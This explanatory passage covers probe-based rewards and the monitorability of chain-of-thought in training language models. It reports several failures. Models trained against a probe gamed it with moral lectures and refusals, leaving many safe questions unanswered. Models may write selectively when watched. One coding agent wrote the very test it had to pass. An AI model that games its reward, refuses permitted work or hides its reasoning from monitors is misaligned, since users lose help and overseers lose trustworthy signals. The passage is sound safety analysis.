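In Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, an earlier project that used probes to reduce a language model's false statements, the probe also remained usable as a monitor. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) had a worse result in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project. Their probe identified correct Countdown solutions almost perfectly in a model with half a billion parameters, but the model's performance collapsed when they added the probe's score to the reward.

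A reliable probe doesn't guarantee useful behaviour either. In another experiment, Fel and colleagues trained two language models to avoid harmful answers, with a score from a frozen copy of each model as the only reward. After 50 updates, the models gave far fewer harmful answers and the original probe was still reliable. After 400 updates for one model and 1,000 for the other, the probe remained reliable, but the models answered harmful requests with long moral lectures or strings of refusals. They answered only 40 and 58 percent of a set of safe questions. As with the greetings in the PURE experiments, there was no separate reward for doing the task, so the models could score well without being helpful.

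### Written thoughts and checkable sub-goals

Many models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers read it for signs of cheating. Rewarding good-looking thoughts, or penalising suspicious ones, can make this text less informative, because a model can earn the reward by changing what it writes without changing what it does. OpenAI says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

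Keeping the chain of thought away from the graders removes one pressure on it, but it may still be incomplete. Booth compares it to a mathematics student's scrap paper and notes that models can be selective about what they write when they suspect someone is watching. Fel and colleagues point out that rewarding only results gives a model no incentive to keep its reasoning readable.

This concern applies more to some step rewards than to others. Suppose a coding agent has to reproduce a bug, fix it and run the existing tests. A designer could reward it for writing "I will now reproduce the bug", or for producing the error on a separate machine that records the result. The first reward depends on the agent's account of its work, but the designer can check the recorded error. Since the agent's descriptions don't affect the second reward, its written reasoning can remain available for monitoring.

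A mathematical proof falls between the two. Its written steps are the work, so a grader has to read them, as in rubric grading. But the designer can choose to grade just the finished proof and not the rough working.

Checkable sub-goals need protection too. In the MONA coding experiment, passing a test was easy to verify, but the agent had written the test. A reward for passing a check encourages honest work only if the agent doesn't control the check and training doesn't give it credit for making later checks easier.
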